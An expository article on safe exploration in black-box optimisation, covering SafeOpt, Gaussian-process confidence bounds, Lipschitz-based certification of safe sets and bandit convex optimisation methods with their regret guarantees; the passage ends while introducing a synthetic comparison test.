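# Safe exploration in black-box optimisation: keeping every query inside a certified safe region

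## What does it mean to optimise an unknown function safely?

Safe exploration in black-box optimisation is the problem of finding the best input to an unknown function without ever trying a harmful one. "Black-box" means that the searcher has no formula for the function and learns about it only by choosing inputs and measuring the results. Engineers face this problem when they tune a running machine, and doctors face it when they adjust a patient's treatment. In both cases, each input is tried on the real machine or patient, so a bad choice can't be undone.

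*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes a typical case, tuning the position controller of a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The controller had two adjustable numbers, called gains, which set how strongly the drone reacted to position errors and to its own speed. To test a pair of gains, the drone moved one metre and received a score for the five-second flight. The scores were noisy, mostly because no two flights started from exactly the same spot. The researchers had one pair of gains with which the drone flew badly but stably. The 10,000 candidate pairs included much better ones and some that were certain to make it crash.

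Ordinary Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score and uses it to choose the next trial. In the drone experiment, it would have started with the pair of gains the model was least certain about, and that pair makes the drone unstable. The safe method never fell below its safety threshold in 30 flight trials.

### The problem stated formally

Write x for an input, a list of d numbers such as the two gains. The objective f(x) is the quantity to maximise. The safety function q(x) is non-negative exactly where x is safe. The learner knows neither function. In round t it picks a query x_t, meaning an input at which it actually takes a measurement, and receives noisy values of f(x_t) and q(x_t). Its task is to

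maximise f(x) subject to q(x) ≥ 0, while keeping q(x_t) ≥ 0 at every query x_t.

The second condition sets the subject apart, since ordinary constrained optimisation asks only that the final answer satisfy the constraint.

In the drone experiment, f was the score and q was the same score minus a threshold. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the problem in this form. One of its test cases was electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord in rats, where f measures the response of the leg muscles and bad electrode settings are often painful. In other applications, f and q measure different quantities. For a chemical reactor, f might be the yield and q the gap between the temperature and its permitted maximum. If several limits apply, q can be the smallest of the gaps.

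The value q(x) at a safe point is its slack, which a learner needs to certify neighbouring points as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore could not set their threshold equal to the starting controller's score, since the starting point would have had no slack. Their threshold was on flight performance, and they expected it to keep the drone stable because unstable flights usually score much worse if the trial lasts long enough. That is plausible, but the choice of q still deserves some suspicion, because any guarantee here is about q and covers the actual harm only as far as q tracks it.

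Methods that climb a slope keep a current solution, the iterate, and estimate the slope there from measurements nearby. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization*, measure at the iterate and at one small displacement along each of the d coordinates. Each estimate therefore takes d + 1 queries, and all of them must be safe, not just the one at the iterate. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs*, also define safety as a property of every sample.

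### Why the learner needs a safe start and a limit on change

If the learner knows of no safe input, then for any first query it picks, some function q consistent with what it knows is negative there. A better algorithm cannot help, because it has no data to work with. Guo and colleagues call it impossible to keep all samples feasible without a feasible starting point. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a feasible starting point, and require it to lie some known distance inside the constraints.

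The seed set is the set of inputs known to be safe before learning starts. One is often available in practice. *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (2022) gives the examples of a robot that begins its mission at a safe spot and a factory that already has mediocre but acceptable process parameters. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still require a non-empty seed set.

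A seed set alone does not let the learner explore safely beyond it. Suppose the learner has measured q(x₀) = 5 at a seed point, without noise. If q may change arbitrarily fast, a function that equals 5 at x₀ and −1 everywhere else fits the data. More measurements at x₀ do not help. Each measurement certifies only the point where it was taken, so the learner can never leave the seed set.

A limit on the rate of change breaks the deadlock. If q changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

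q(x′) ≥ q(x₀) − L‖x′ − x₀‖,

where ‖x′ − x₀‖ is the distance between the two points. With L = 2 and a slack of 5, every point within 2.5 units is safe. The learner can measure at one of those points and repeat the argument from there, which is the seed of the SafeOpt algorithm of Sui and colleagues.

The learner must know the value of the limit L, not only that some finite L exists, because it needs that value to compute the radius. It cannot simply estimate L first, because, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the estimate requires queries that already have to be safe.

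These assumptions also restrict what the learner can find. Suppose two regions of safe inputs are separated by unsafe inputs. Every point within the certified radius is safe, so the radius can never span the gap, and a learner that starts in the region with the worse optimum stays there. Sui and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best point in the reachable safe set instead of the global optimum. This set contains all inputs that the learner could ever certify from the seed set at a given measurement accuracy.

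### Basic definitions

**Lipschitz continuity** is the bound on change used above. A function q is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. For example, if each turn of a valve changes a boiler's temperature by at most 3 degrees, then L = 3. When the boiler is 12 degrees below its safety limit, up to four turns in either direction are safe.

**Smoothness** limits how fast the slope changes. A function is smooth with constant M if ‖∇q(x) − ∇q(x′)‖ ≤ M‖x − x′‖, where ∇q is the gradient, the list of slopes in each coordinate. It follows that

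q(x′) ≥ q(x) + ∇q(x)·(x′ − x) − (M/2)‖x′ − x‖².

On the interval from −10 to 10, the function q(x) = 1 − x² has a Lipschitz constant of 20, so from x = 0, where the slack is 1, the Lipschitz argument certifies a step of only 0.05. Its smoothness constant is 2, so a learner that knows the slope at 0 is zero can certify a step of 1, which reaches the true boundary. Usmanova and colleagues (2022) prefer smoothness constants because a Lipschitz constant can depend heavily on the size of the region, and the steps it certifies in the middle are then far too small.

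A maximisation problem is called **convex** when f and q are concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on either function's graph never rises above that graph. For example, q(x) = 1 − x² is concave and its safe inputs form a single interval from −1 to 1, whereas q(x) = x² − 1 is not concave and its safe inputs form two separate intervals, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1. In a convex problem, every local maximum is also a global one. Without convexity, gradient methods are usually guaranteed only to find a stationary point, where no small permitted move improves f to first order. Some results require strong convexity, which means a minimum amount of curvature everywhere. The function −x² meets this condition, but a straight line does not.

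**Noise** is the difference between a measurement and the true value. Most proofs assume it averages to zero and is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Averaging n independent repeats at the same input divides σ by √n, so a hundred repeats reduce a typical error of 1 degree to 0.1 degrees. Guo and colleagues assume exact measurements, which makes safety much easier to prove.

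**Sample complexity** is the number of queries needed to come within a stated error ε of the target solution. If it grows like d²/ε², where d is the number of adjustable inputs, then halving ε or doubling d quadruples the number of queries. Sample complexity doesn't include computing time, so a method may need few queries and still take hours to choose each one.

**Regret** is the total objective value lost, over all rounds, compared with always choosing the best safe point. If the best safe point yields 10 and the learner's first three queries yield 7, 9 and 10, its regret is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Some papers instead report the gap between the benchmark and the best query so far, which is zero after the third query in this example. Sui and colleagues use this second measure, and in their synthetic test a method with no safety rule achieved negative regret because it found higher values outside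 the reachable safe set.

### Gaussian-process regression

The Lipschitz argument uses nothing but a worst case. Much of the field adds a statistical model, the Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty at every input. Formally, it treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables. The kernel k(x, x′) fixes how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

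k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 when the inputs coincide and fades with distance. The length-scale ℓ determines how quickly it fades. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a related kernel with a length-scale of 0.05 for each gain, on the view that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 could already alter performance a great deal.

Suppose the learner has measured values y = (y₁, …, yₙ) at inputs x₁, …, xₙ with noise variance σ². Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, I the identity matrix, and k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each measured one. With a prior mean of zero, the predicted mean μ(x) and the predicted standard deviation s(x) are

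μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, with weights that depend on how strongly the kernel correlates x with each measured input. The variance starts at its prior level k(x, x) and shrinks near the data. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the learner measured, not on the values it measured.

The learner uses these two quantities to form a lower bound, μ(x) − βs(x), and an upper bound, μ(x) + βs(x), where β is the confidence multiplier (some papers write it as √β). An input passes the safety test when the lower bound on q is at least zero. For example, suppose q has been measured once, with y = 1 and noise variance 0.01, and the kernel is squared exponential with ℓ = 1.

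| Distance from the measured input | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Lower bound with multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 |

An input at a distance of 0.5 fails the test even though the model predicts a comfortably safe value of 0.87, because the uncertainty grows faster than the prediction falls. The certified range ends at about 0.46, or about 0.31 with a multiplier of 3, so a more cautious multiplier means shorter moves and more experiments.

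Choosing the multiplier properly is harder than it looks. An interval of two standard deviations covers about 95% of cases at one input, under the model's own assumptions. A safety proof needs the bounds to hold at all inputs and in all rounds together, for one fixed function that nobody drew from a Gaussian process. Fiedler and colleagues identify the following multiplier, from a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan, as the one that analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms most often use:

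β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R describes the size of the noise, δ is the permitted probability that the bounds fail, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have carried about the function. B is the RKHS norm bound, an assumed upper limit on the function's complexity relative to the kernel. The RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the family of functions built from kernel-shaped bumps and limits of their sums. With the kernel above, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3, and a function that varies much faster than the length-scale suggests has a far larger norm for its height. Implementations commonly replace this formula with a constant multiplier, 2 in the drone experiment, so the proof no longer applies.

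### Hard safety and its weaker relatives

Hard safety means that no query may be unsafe. With exact measurements and a correct Lipschitz constant a learner can meet this standard with certainty. With noise it can meet it only with high probability, and the usual statement is that

P(q(x_t) ≥ 0 for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Because "for every t" is inside the probability, the guarantee covers the whole run rather than each query separately. If each of 100 queries is independently safe with probability 0.99, the whole run is safe with probability of only about 0.37. One standard solution is to divide the permitted failure probability among all the checks. Usmanova and colleagues (2022) divide it by the number of iterations times the number of constraints. For 100 iterations, one constraint and a total failure probability of 1%, each check may then fail with probability 0.0001.

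Several related problems have similar names but weaker requirements. If the seventh of 30 drone flights crashes but the gains chosen at the end are excellent, the run fails under hard safety but succeeds in constrained Bayesian optimisation, where only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the constrained version, which explicitly permits violations along the way, from the safe version, which permits none. A constrained optimiser may, for instance, multiply the improvement it expects from an input by the probability that the input is feasible, and so accept a fairly risky trial if the expected improvement is large enough.

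A limited failure budget lies between the two. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) treats this budget as a parameter of the general problem, in which the search fails once it has used up its budget of unsafe evaluations. Hard safety corresponds to a budget of zero. A positive budget suits cases such as a simulation that occasionally crashes, where each failure wastes money but hurts nobody.

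Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues formalised in 2016, relax the requirement differently. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In the conservative version, the learner also has a default option, and its total reward must never fall below a set fraction of what the default would have earned. If the default earns 10 per round and the fraction is 90%, a learner that has earned 200 in twenty rounds needs only 189 after the next one, so that round can yield nothing. This may be acceptable to a shop that tests prices, but it does not protect a patient with electrodes on the spinal cord, because good sessions do not cancel an injury.

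Hard safety is therefore the right requirement only where a single violation would do serious damage. Fiedler and colleagues say that if a robot's crash means only a failed trial, a different algorithm is a better choice than a SafeOpt-type method, because allowing a few crashes may permit bolder exploration and lead to a better final policy.

### Where the problem came from

Classical optimisation had methods that stay inside the constraints long before safe learning. The method of feasible directions goes back at least to the 1960s. Interior-point methods, now routine for linear and quadratic problems, keep every step inside by adding a barrier term to the objective that grows without limit towards the boundary. These methods generally relied on knowing the constraints, or at least their exact gradients. Other classical methods step outside the feasible set and project back onto it, so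 they are no use to a learner that does not know where the set ends. Usmanova and colleagues extended the barrier idea to unknown constraints in 2019. They built on a step-size rule that Hinder and Ye had proved for exact gradients, and showed how to keep every measurement feasible with high probability using only noisy function values.

The other line of work comes from machine learning. Kim and colleagues trace early work to evolutionary computing, where a 2009 method by Kaji and colleagues screened each candidate before evaluation by giving it the same label, safe or unsafe, as its nearest evaluated neighbour. This assumes that the boundary between safe and unsafe never falls between a candidate and that neighbour. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) aimed to build accurate models of combustion engines and gas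 turbines from measurements, rather than find the best operating point, without entering critical operating regions. They used a Gaussian-process classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions and proved an upper bound on the probability of failure.

SafeOpt, published the same year, combined safe exploration with the search for a maximum. The most closely related Gaussian-process methods did little to ensure safety. Bandit algorithms accepted low rewards to gain information, and algorithms that map where a function crosses a threshold sampled points both above and below it. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on synthetic functions, film ratings and recorded spinal-stimulation data. Berkenkamp and colleagues described their drone flights as the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot.

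## How is every query kept inside a region whose boundary is known?

Safety is easiest to guarantee when the learner knows the safe region in advance and only the objective f is unknown. For example, a company that divides a weekly advertising budget among d channels knows which divisions it can afford, but not which earns the most. Suppose that the safe region K is convex, so that every point on a straight line between two safe points is also safe, and that f is concave.

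A learner that sees only function values must estimate the slope of f from queries around its current iterate. If the iterate is on the boundary of the safe region, some of those queries fall outside, so the learner has to keep a margin. It would need no margin if it could observe the gradient directly, because it would then know which way to move even from the boundary. The learner can't avoid the boundary altogether, since the best point is often there, and a linear objective always has a best point on the boundary.

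### A slope from one measurement

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, solved this problem with one query per round. They allowed f to change arbitrarily between rounds, as the advertiser's profits might if the economy crashed, so the learner can never measure the same function twice. Regret then compares the learner with the best single point in hindsight.

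At the iterate x, the learner draws a random direction u of length 1, queries x + δu and computes

g = (d/δ) f(x + δu) u.

Here δ is the exploration radius, not a failure probability. A single estimate is almost useless, but the average is correct. In one dimension, u is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose x = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and f has slope 3, with f(0.55) = 2.15 and f(0.45) = 1.85. The estimate is 43 if the learner steps right and −37 if it steps left. The average of the two is 3, which is the slope of f.

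The average of g is exactly the gradient of a smoothed objective, even where f has kinks. The smoothed objective's value at x is the mean of f over a ball of radius δ around x. The method's bias is the change in value caused by smoothing, which is at most Lδ if f has Lipschitz constant L. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, traces the estimator to a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin, and notes that Kleinberg published essentially the same algorithm independently of Flaxman and colleagues.

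### Shrinking the region

Place the origin inside K, and let r be the radius of a ball around the origin that fits into K. The learner picks a fraction α and confines its iterates to (1 − α)K, a copy of K scaled down towards the origin. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw u, query x + δu and compute g.
2. Move the iterate to x + ηg, where η is the step size.
3. If the new point lies outside (1 − α)K, replace it with the nearest point of (1 − α)K. This is the projection.

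The point reached in step 2 may lie far outside K, but this is safe because the learner never queries it. The learner computes the projection without making any queries, which it can do only because it knows K.

Every query stays inside K as long as δ ≤ αr. The iterate is (1 − α)z for some point z in K. The displacement δu has length at most αr, so it equals αw for some w in the ball of radius r, which K contains. The query is therefore (1 − α)z + αw, a weighted average of two points in K, and it lies in K because K is convex.

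This argument uses no property of f, so every query stays inside the region with certainty, not just with high probability. This holds even when noise, a wrong Lipschitz constant or an adversarial sequence of objectives ruins the learner's performance.

In the unit ball, r = 1, so an exploration radius of 0.05 needs α = 0.05. Iterates stay within radius 0.95 and queries within radius 1. If f rises with slope 3 towards a best point on the boundary, its value at the best permitted iterate is up to 0.15 lower than at that point.

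A thin region loses more to this shrinking. In a rectangle of 2 by 0.02, r is 0.01, so even an exploration radius of δ = 0.001 requires α = 0.1. The learner then gives up 0.1 at each end of the long side, a hundred times the margin it needs there. Flaxman and colleagues reduce this loss by first rescaling the coordinates so that K contains a ball of radius 1 and fits inside one of radius about d.

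### Choosing the exploration radius

Halving δ to 0.025 halves the loss from the margin in the unit ball to 0.075. However, the estimate has length d|f|/δ, so its length doubles and its variance quadruples. In the one-dimensional example, the two possible estimates become 83 and −77, and their average is still 3.

The best compromise depends on the number of rounds, T. Suppose that |f| never exceeds C and that no point of K is further than D from the origin. Gradient steps with estimates no longer than G have an expected regret of at most DG√T on the smoothed objective, and here G = dC/δ. Smoothing and the margin together add at most (3L + 2C/r)δT. In total,

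expected regret ≤ DdC√T/δ + (3L + 2C/r)δT.

The first term falls as δ grows and the second rises. They are equal when δ is proportional to T^(−1/4), and each is then of order T^(3/4). The average loss per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

If f has no known Lipschitz constant, the guarantee weakens to T^(5/6), because a bounded concave function can be very steep near the boundary. Within (1 − α)K its slope is at most 2C/(αr), so the learner has to choose a larger α than safety alone requires.

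Some of the scatter is avoidable. Subtracting 2 from both measurements in the example changes the estimates from 43 and −37 to 3 and 3. Flaxman and colleagues suggest subtracting the previous round's value when the objective changes slowly. A learner that can query the same function at both x + δu and x − δu can instead use the difference between the two values. Lattimore explains that two noise-free evaluations give the slope along u to any precision, so δ and the margin can be tiny. If each measurement has its own noise, however, a smaller δ again makes the estimate noisier. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per measurement, the slope estimate from two queries has a standard deviation of 1.4 at δ = 0.05 and 2.8 at δ = 0.025.

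### A margin that depends on direction

For smooth f, the bias from averaging over the ball falls to order δ², but shrinking the region to leave a margin still adds order δ to the regret in every round. Lattimore shows that no tuning can then bring the regret bound below T^(3/4), even for linear objectives.

Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin (2008), in *Competing in the Dark*, removed this obstacle for linear objectives with a barrier of the kind that interior-point methods use. A convex barrier Φ is self-concordant if its curvature cannot change too abruptly. Formally, in every direction h,

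|D³Φ(x)[h, h, h]| ≤ 2 (D²Φ(x)[h, h])^(3/2),

where D² and D³ are the second and third derivatives along h. For a region with linear limits aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, one such barrier is −Σ ln(bᵢ − aᵢ·x). For the unit ball, −ln(1 − ‖x‖²) works.

Let H(x) be the matrix of second derivatives of Φ at x. The Dikin ellipsoid at x is the set of points y with

(y − x)ᵀ H(x) (y − x) ≤ 1,

and it lies inside K for every interior point x. With the single limit x ≤ 1, the barrier is −ln(1 − x) and its second derivative is 1/(1 − x)². The ellipsoid then contains all points within 1 − x of x, so it just touches the limit. In the unit ball, it flattens as the iterate moves outwards:

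| Iterate's distance from the centre | Reach towards the boundary | Reach sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

At 0.95, the ellipsoid extends as far outwards as the earlier ball of radius 0.05, but more than four times as far sideways. The iterate can also move on to 0.99, which is impossible with the fixed margin.

In each round, the learner computes the axes of the ellipsoid, which are the eigenvectors eᵢ of H(x). The axis along eᵢ has half-length 1/√λᵢ, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. The learner picks one end of one axis at random, queries that point, y = x ± eᵢ/√λᵢ, and computes g = ±d f(y) √λᵢ eᵢ. This is an estimate of the gradient of f that is correct on average when f is linear. The next iterate is the x that maximises η(g₁ + … + g_t)·x − Φ(x).

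Near the boundary, the short axis has a very large λᵢ, so the estimates along it are also very large. They hardly move the iterate because the barrier curves just as sharply in that direction. The regret bound depends on gᵀH(x)⁻¹g instead of the squared length gᵀg, so λᵢ cancels and leaves d²f(y)² however close the boundary is.

For |f| ≤ 1, Abernethy and colleagues prove an expected regret of at most 16d√(ϑT ln T) against any fixed point slightly inside K. The barrier's parameter ϑ is 1 for the ball and m for a region with m linear limits. This bound grows much more slowly than T^(3/4), but its constant is so large that, for a linear objective of slope 1 on the unit disc, it becomes smaller than the shrunken region's bound only after more than 50,000 rounds.

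The ends of the axes can also lie very close to the boundary. From radius 0.95, a query can land at 0.99998, which is still inside the region but leaves almost no margin for a machine that misses its settings slightly. One variant that Lattimore analyses goes at most half as far.

### What later methods achieve

The ellipsoid alone does not give √T regret for curved objectives. According to Lattimore, barrier methods achieve regret of order T^(3/4) for any bounded concave f, even without a Lipschitz constant, T^(2/3) if f is also smooth, and √T if f is smooth and strongly concave, ignoring logarithmic factors.

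*Kernel-based methods for bandit convex optimization* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lee, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time method with √T regret for general concave objectives, but its bound grows like d^9.5 √T. Ignoring constants, that is smaller than the 2005 method's √d T^(3/4) on the unit ball only when T exceeds d³⁶, which is about 69 billion rounds for two inputs.

Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret*, cut the growth to d^(3/2) √T. Their learner draws a point from a Gaussian distribution, which may fall outside K. If the point lies outside a slightly shrunken copy of K, the learner queries the place where the line from the origin to the point leaves that copy, and extrapolates from there. The learner can therefore explore widely without a wide margin, which can shrink like 1/√T instead of T^(−1/4). This result is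 about growth rates, though, and the logarithmic factors in the bound exceed 10¹⁶ for ten inputs, 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of 10%.

Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, prove that no method can improve on the old method's rate of √d T^(3/4) by more than a constant factor on the ball when T lies between about d² and d^(10/3). For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 to 4.6 million rounds. In their hard examples, the learner gets useful information about the best point only inside a narrow tube, which it must first use queries to find. Two GPT models developed the proof under the researchers' guidance. For longer runs, the lower bound is d^(4/3) √T, so the rate Bakhtiari and colleagues achieve is within a factor of d^(1/6) of the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

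Both older methods are still in use. *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Efficient Communication* (2026) combines the one-point estimate with projection onto a shrunken region, and *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses* (2026) uses the Dikin ellipsoid.

### Why an unknown region rules these methods out

A learner that doesn't know K cannot scale it down or project onto it. Every convex region has a self-concordant barrier, but Usmanova and colleagues say that constructing one is impossible when the constraints are unknown. *Best-of-Three-Worlds Linear Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Adaptive Regret Bounds* (2023) also notes that such a barrier is not always efficient to compute.

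The natural substitute is −ln q(x), which a learner could estimate from measured slack. But the Dikin ellipsoid is guaranteed to stay inside the safe region only if the barrier is self-concordant throughout that region, and measurements around one point cannot establish this. For example, if q(x) = 1 − x⁴, the safe region lies between −1 and 1. The first and second derivatives of q are both zero at x = 0, so −ln q has no curvature there and the ellipsoid is the entire line, including x = 5, where q is −624. Even knowing the exact slack, slope and curvature at 0 would not reveal the mistake. Usmanova and colleagues therefore pair their logarithmic barrier with a known smoothness constant.

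## How does a certified safe set grow from a few safe points?

A learner that does not know the safe region must map it while optimising. Without noise, it can extend the seed set by the Lipschitz argument, which certifies every point within q(x)/L of a measured safe point x. It can then measure some of the newly certified points and repeat the argument from them. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses confidence bounds to extend the set from noisy measurements. Stenger and colleagues still call using confidence bounds the most popular way to identify the safe set.

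### How far the set can grow

With noise, the learner knows q at a point only to within some error ε, so the slack it can rely on may be ε less than the true slack. From a set S of safe points, it can then certify

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x′ : q(x) − ε − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for some x in S}.

Applying the one-step reachability operator to the seed set S₀ gives the points that the learner can certify in one step. Applying it again to the result gives the points that the learner can certify within two steps, and so on. The limit is the reachable safe set, R̄_ε(S₀).

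In this example, the inputs lie on a line, L = 2, ε = 0.1 and the seed is at x = 0. The table shows how the safe set grows to the right.

| Furthest certified point | Slack there | Further distance certified, (slack − 0.1)/2 | New furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The safe set stops growing at 0.90, which is still a safe input. The true boundary lies at 0.95 or beyond, because q needs a distance of at least 0.05 to fall from 0.1 to zero. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that requiring an accuracy of ε amounts to requiring a minimum slack of ε.

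A larger L slows the expansion. With L = 4, the first step covers 0.225 instead of 0.45, although smaller and smaller steps still approach the point where the slack is 0.1. If L is too small, the learner can certify unsafe points. With L = 1, it would certify everything up to 0.9 from the seed alone, but a function that falls by 2 per unit is negative beyond 0.5.

SafeOpt works on a finite set of candidate inputs, usually a grid, where a large L also makes the final safe set smaller. To certify a neighbouring grid point, the learner needs a slack of at least ε plus L times the grid spacing. With ε = 0.1 and a spacing of 0.05, the required slack is 0.2 for L = 2 and 0.3 for L = 4. A single L for the whole domain also has to cover the steepest part, even if that part is unsafe and the learner never queries it. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) describes a test problem with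 much steeper slopes at the edge of the search space than in the safe regions, which made SafeOpt highly risk-averse.

### SafeOpt step by step

In Sui and colleagues' version, q is f minus a threshold, so one Gaussian process models both. Before the first round, the algorithm assigns each seed point the interval from 0 to infinity for q, and each other candidate the whole real line. Each round then has five steps:

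1. Compute the interval μ(x) ± βs(x) for every candidate and intersect it with the candidate's interval from the previous round. Call the ends of the result l(x) and u(x).
2. Certify every x′ for which l(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 at some x that was already certified.
3. List the potential maximisers. These are the certified points whose upper bound u is at least as high as the best lower bound l in the certified set.
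4. List the expanders. These are the certified points x with u(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for at least one uncertified x′, so a high enough value at x would certify something new.
5. Query the point with the widest interval, u(x) − l(x), among the potential maximisers and expanders, and update the Gaussian process.

The algorithm thus uses lower bounds to decide what is safe and upper bounds to decide what is worth measuring.

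Because of the intersection in step 1, l never falls and u never rises, so the certified set never shrinks. Without it, an unlucky measurement could lower l(x) and remove points from the certified set. But the intersection also prevents later data from correcting a lower bound that is too high.

In one example round, L = 2 and the candidates are at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The lower bound of 0.9 at x = 0 certifies everything up to 0.45, so only 0.6 is still uncertified.

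| Certified point | Bounds on q | Width | Potential maximiser? | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.75 | 0.65 | no | no |
| 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.7 | 0.55 | no | yes |

SafeOpt queries 0.4 rather than 0.2, where the interval is wider, because the point at 0.2 cannot be the best one and even a value of 0.75 there would let the learner certify points only up to 0.575. If the query narrows the interval at 0.4 to [0.45, 0.6], the learner can certify points up to 0.625, including the one at 0.6.

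The certified set often stays the same for several rounds while the intervals narrow, then grows once a lower bound rises far enough. The learner can stop when no potential maximiser or expander has an interval wider than ε. It then recommends the certified point with the highest lower bound on f.

Defining safety as a minimum level of performance does not suit every machine. A drone controller with high gains may follow its target closely on average and still overshoot. SafeOpt-MC, an extension by Berkenkamp and colleagues, therefore models f and each safety function separately. It certifies a point only if the point passes the test for every constraint, and it queries the point where the uncertainty about any one of these functions is largest.

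### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues assume that f has Lipschitz constant L and an RKHS norm of at most B, that the noise is bounded and averages to zero, and that every seed point is safe. They choose the confidence multiplier so that β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where δ is again the permitted failure probability and γ the limit on the information from t measurements. Let t* be the first round for which

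t* / (β²γ) ≥ C (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every query is safe, and from round t* onwards the recommended point x̂ satisfies

f(x̂) ≥ f*_ε − ε,

where f*_ε is the highest value of f in the reachable safe set R̄_ε(S₀).

On the right-hand side, |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of candidates the learner could certify if it knew the function perfectly. The number of queries needed increases with this count, with a smaller ε, and with the noise level σ, because C grows with σ. On the left-hand side, β and γ also depend on the number of rounds, but γ grows only logarithmically on a finite set of candidates, so some t* always exists.

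The bound t* can be very large. With 1,000 reachable candidates, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 173,500. If β were 2 and γ were 10, t* would be about 7 million, and the multiplier that the theorem prescribes would be in the thousands. The theorem proves that the search ends in the right place, but it isn't useful for forecasting how long the search takes, because it allows for the worst case, in which the learner has to narrow its intervals again for each new point.

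The benchmark f*_ε is also lower than the best safe value overall. In the line example, if f rises all the way to the boundary, the benchmark is the value at 0.90, not at 0.95 or beyond. If a much better safe region lies elsewhere, the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will find it.

### Why the set either grows or is complete

Safety follows from the intervals. If they all contain the true values, then l(x) ≤ q(x), and any certified x′ satisfies

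q(x′) ≥ q(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ l(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0.

While the certified set is not growing, no point can join the potential maximisers or the expanders, because upper bounds only fall and the best lower bound only rises. The learner keeps querying whichever point in these shrinking sets has the widest interval. Since γ limits the total information, every interval there is at most ε wide after roughly Cβ²γ/ε² queries.

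Suppose that the learner has still not certified the whole reachable safe set. Then some uncertified point x′ is one step away from a certified point z, which means that

q(z) − ε − L‖z − x′‖ ≥ 0.

The upper bound at z is at least q(z), so z is an expander and its interval is at most ε wide. The lower bound at z is therefore at least q(z) − ε, which is enough to certify x′. So the set must grow unless it already contains every reachable point. In the line example, the slack at 0.45 is 0.8. Once the interval there is at most 0.1 wide, the lower bound is at least 0.7, and the learner can certify points up to 0.80.

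Each time the certified set grows, it gains at least one point. Valid bounds never certify a point outside R̄₀(S₀), so the set can grow at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times. The search is complete after one more period without growth, which explains the "+ 1" in the theorem. By then the learner also knows the value of the best certified point to within ε, because that point is always a potential maximiser.

### The synthetic test

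Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other methods. GP-UCB, a standard method without a safety rule, queries the input with the highest upper bound in the whole domain. Safe-UCB applies the same rule only to the points that SafeOpt's test certifies.

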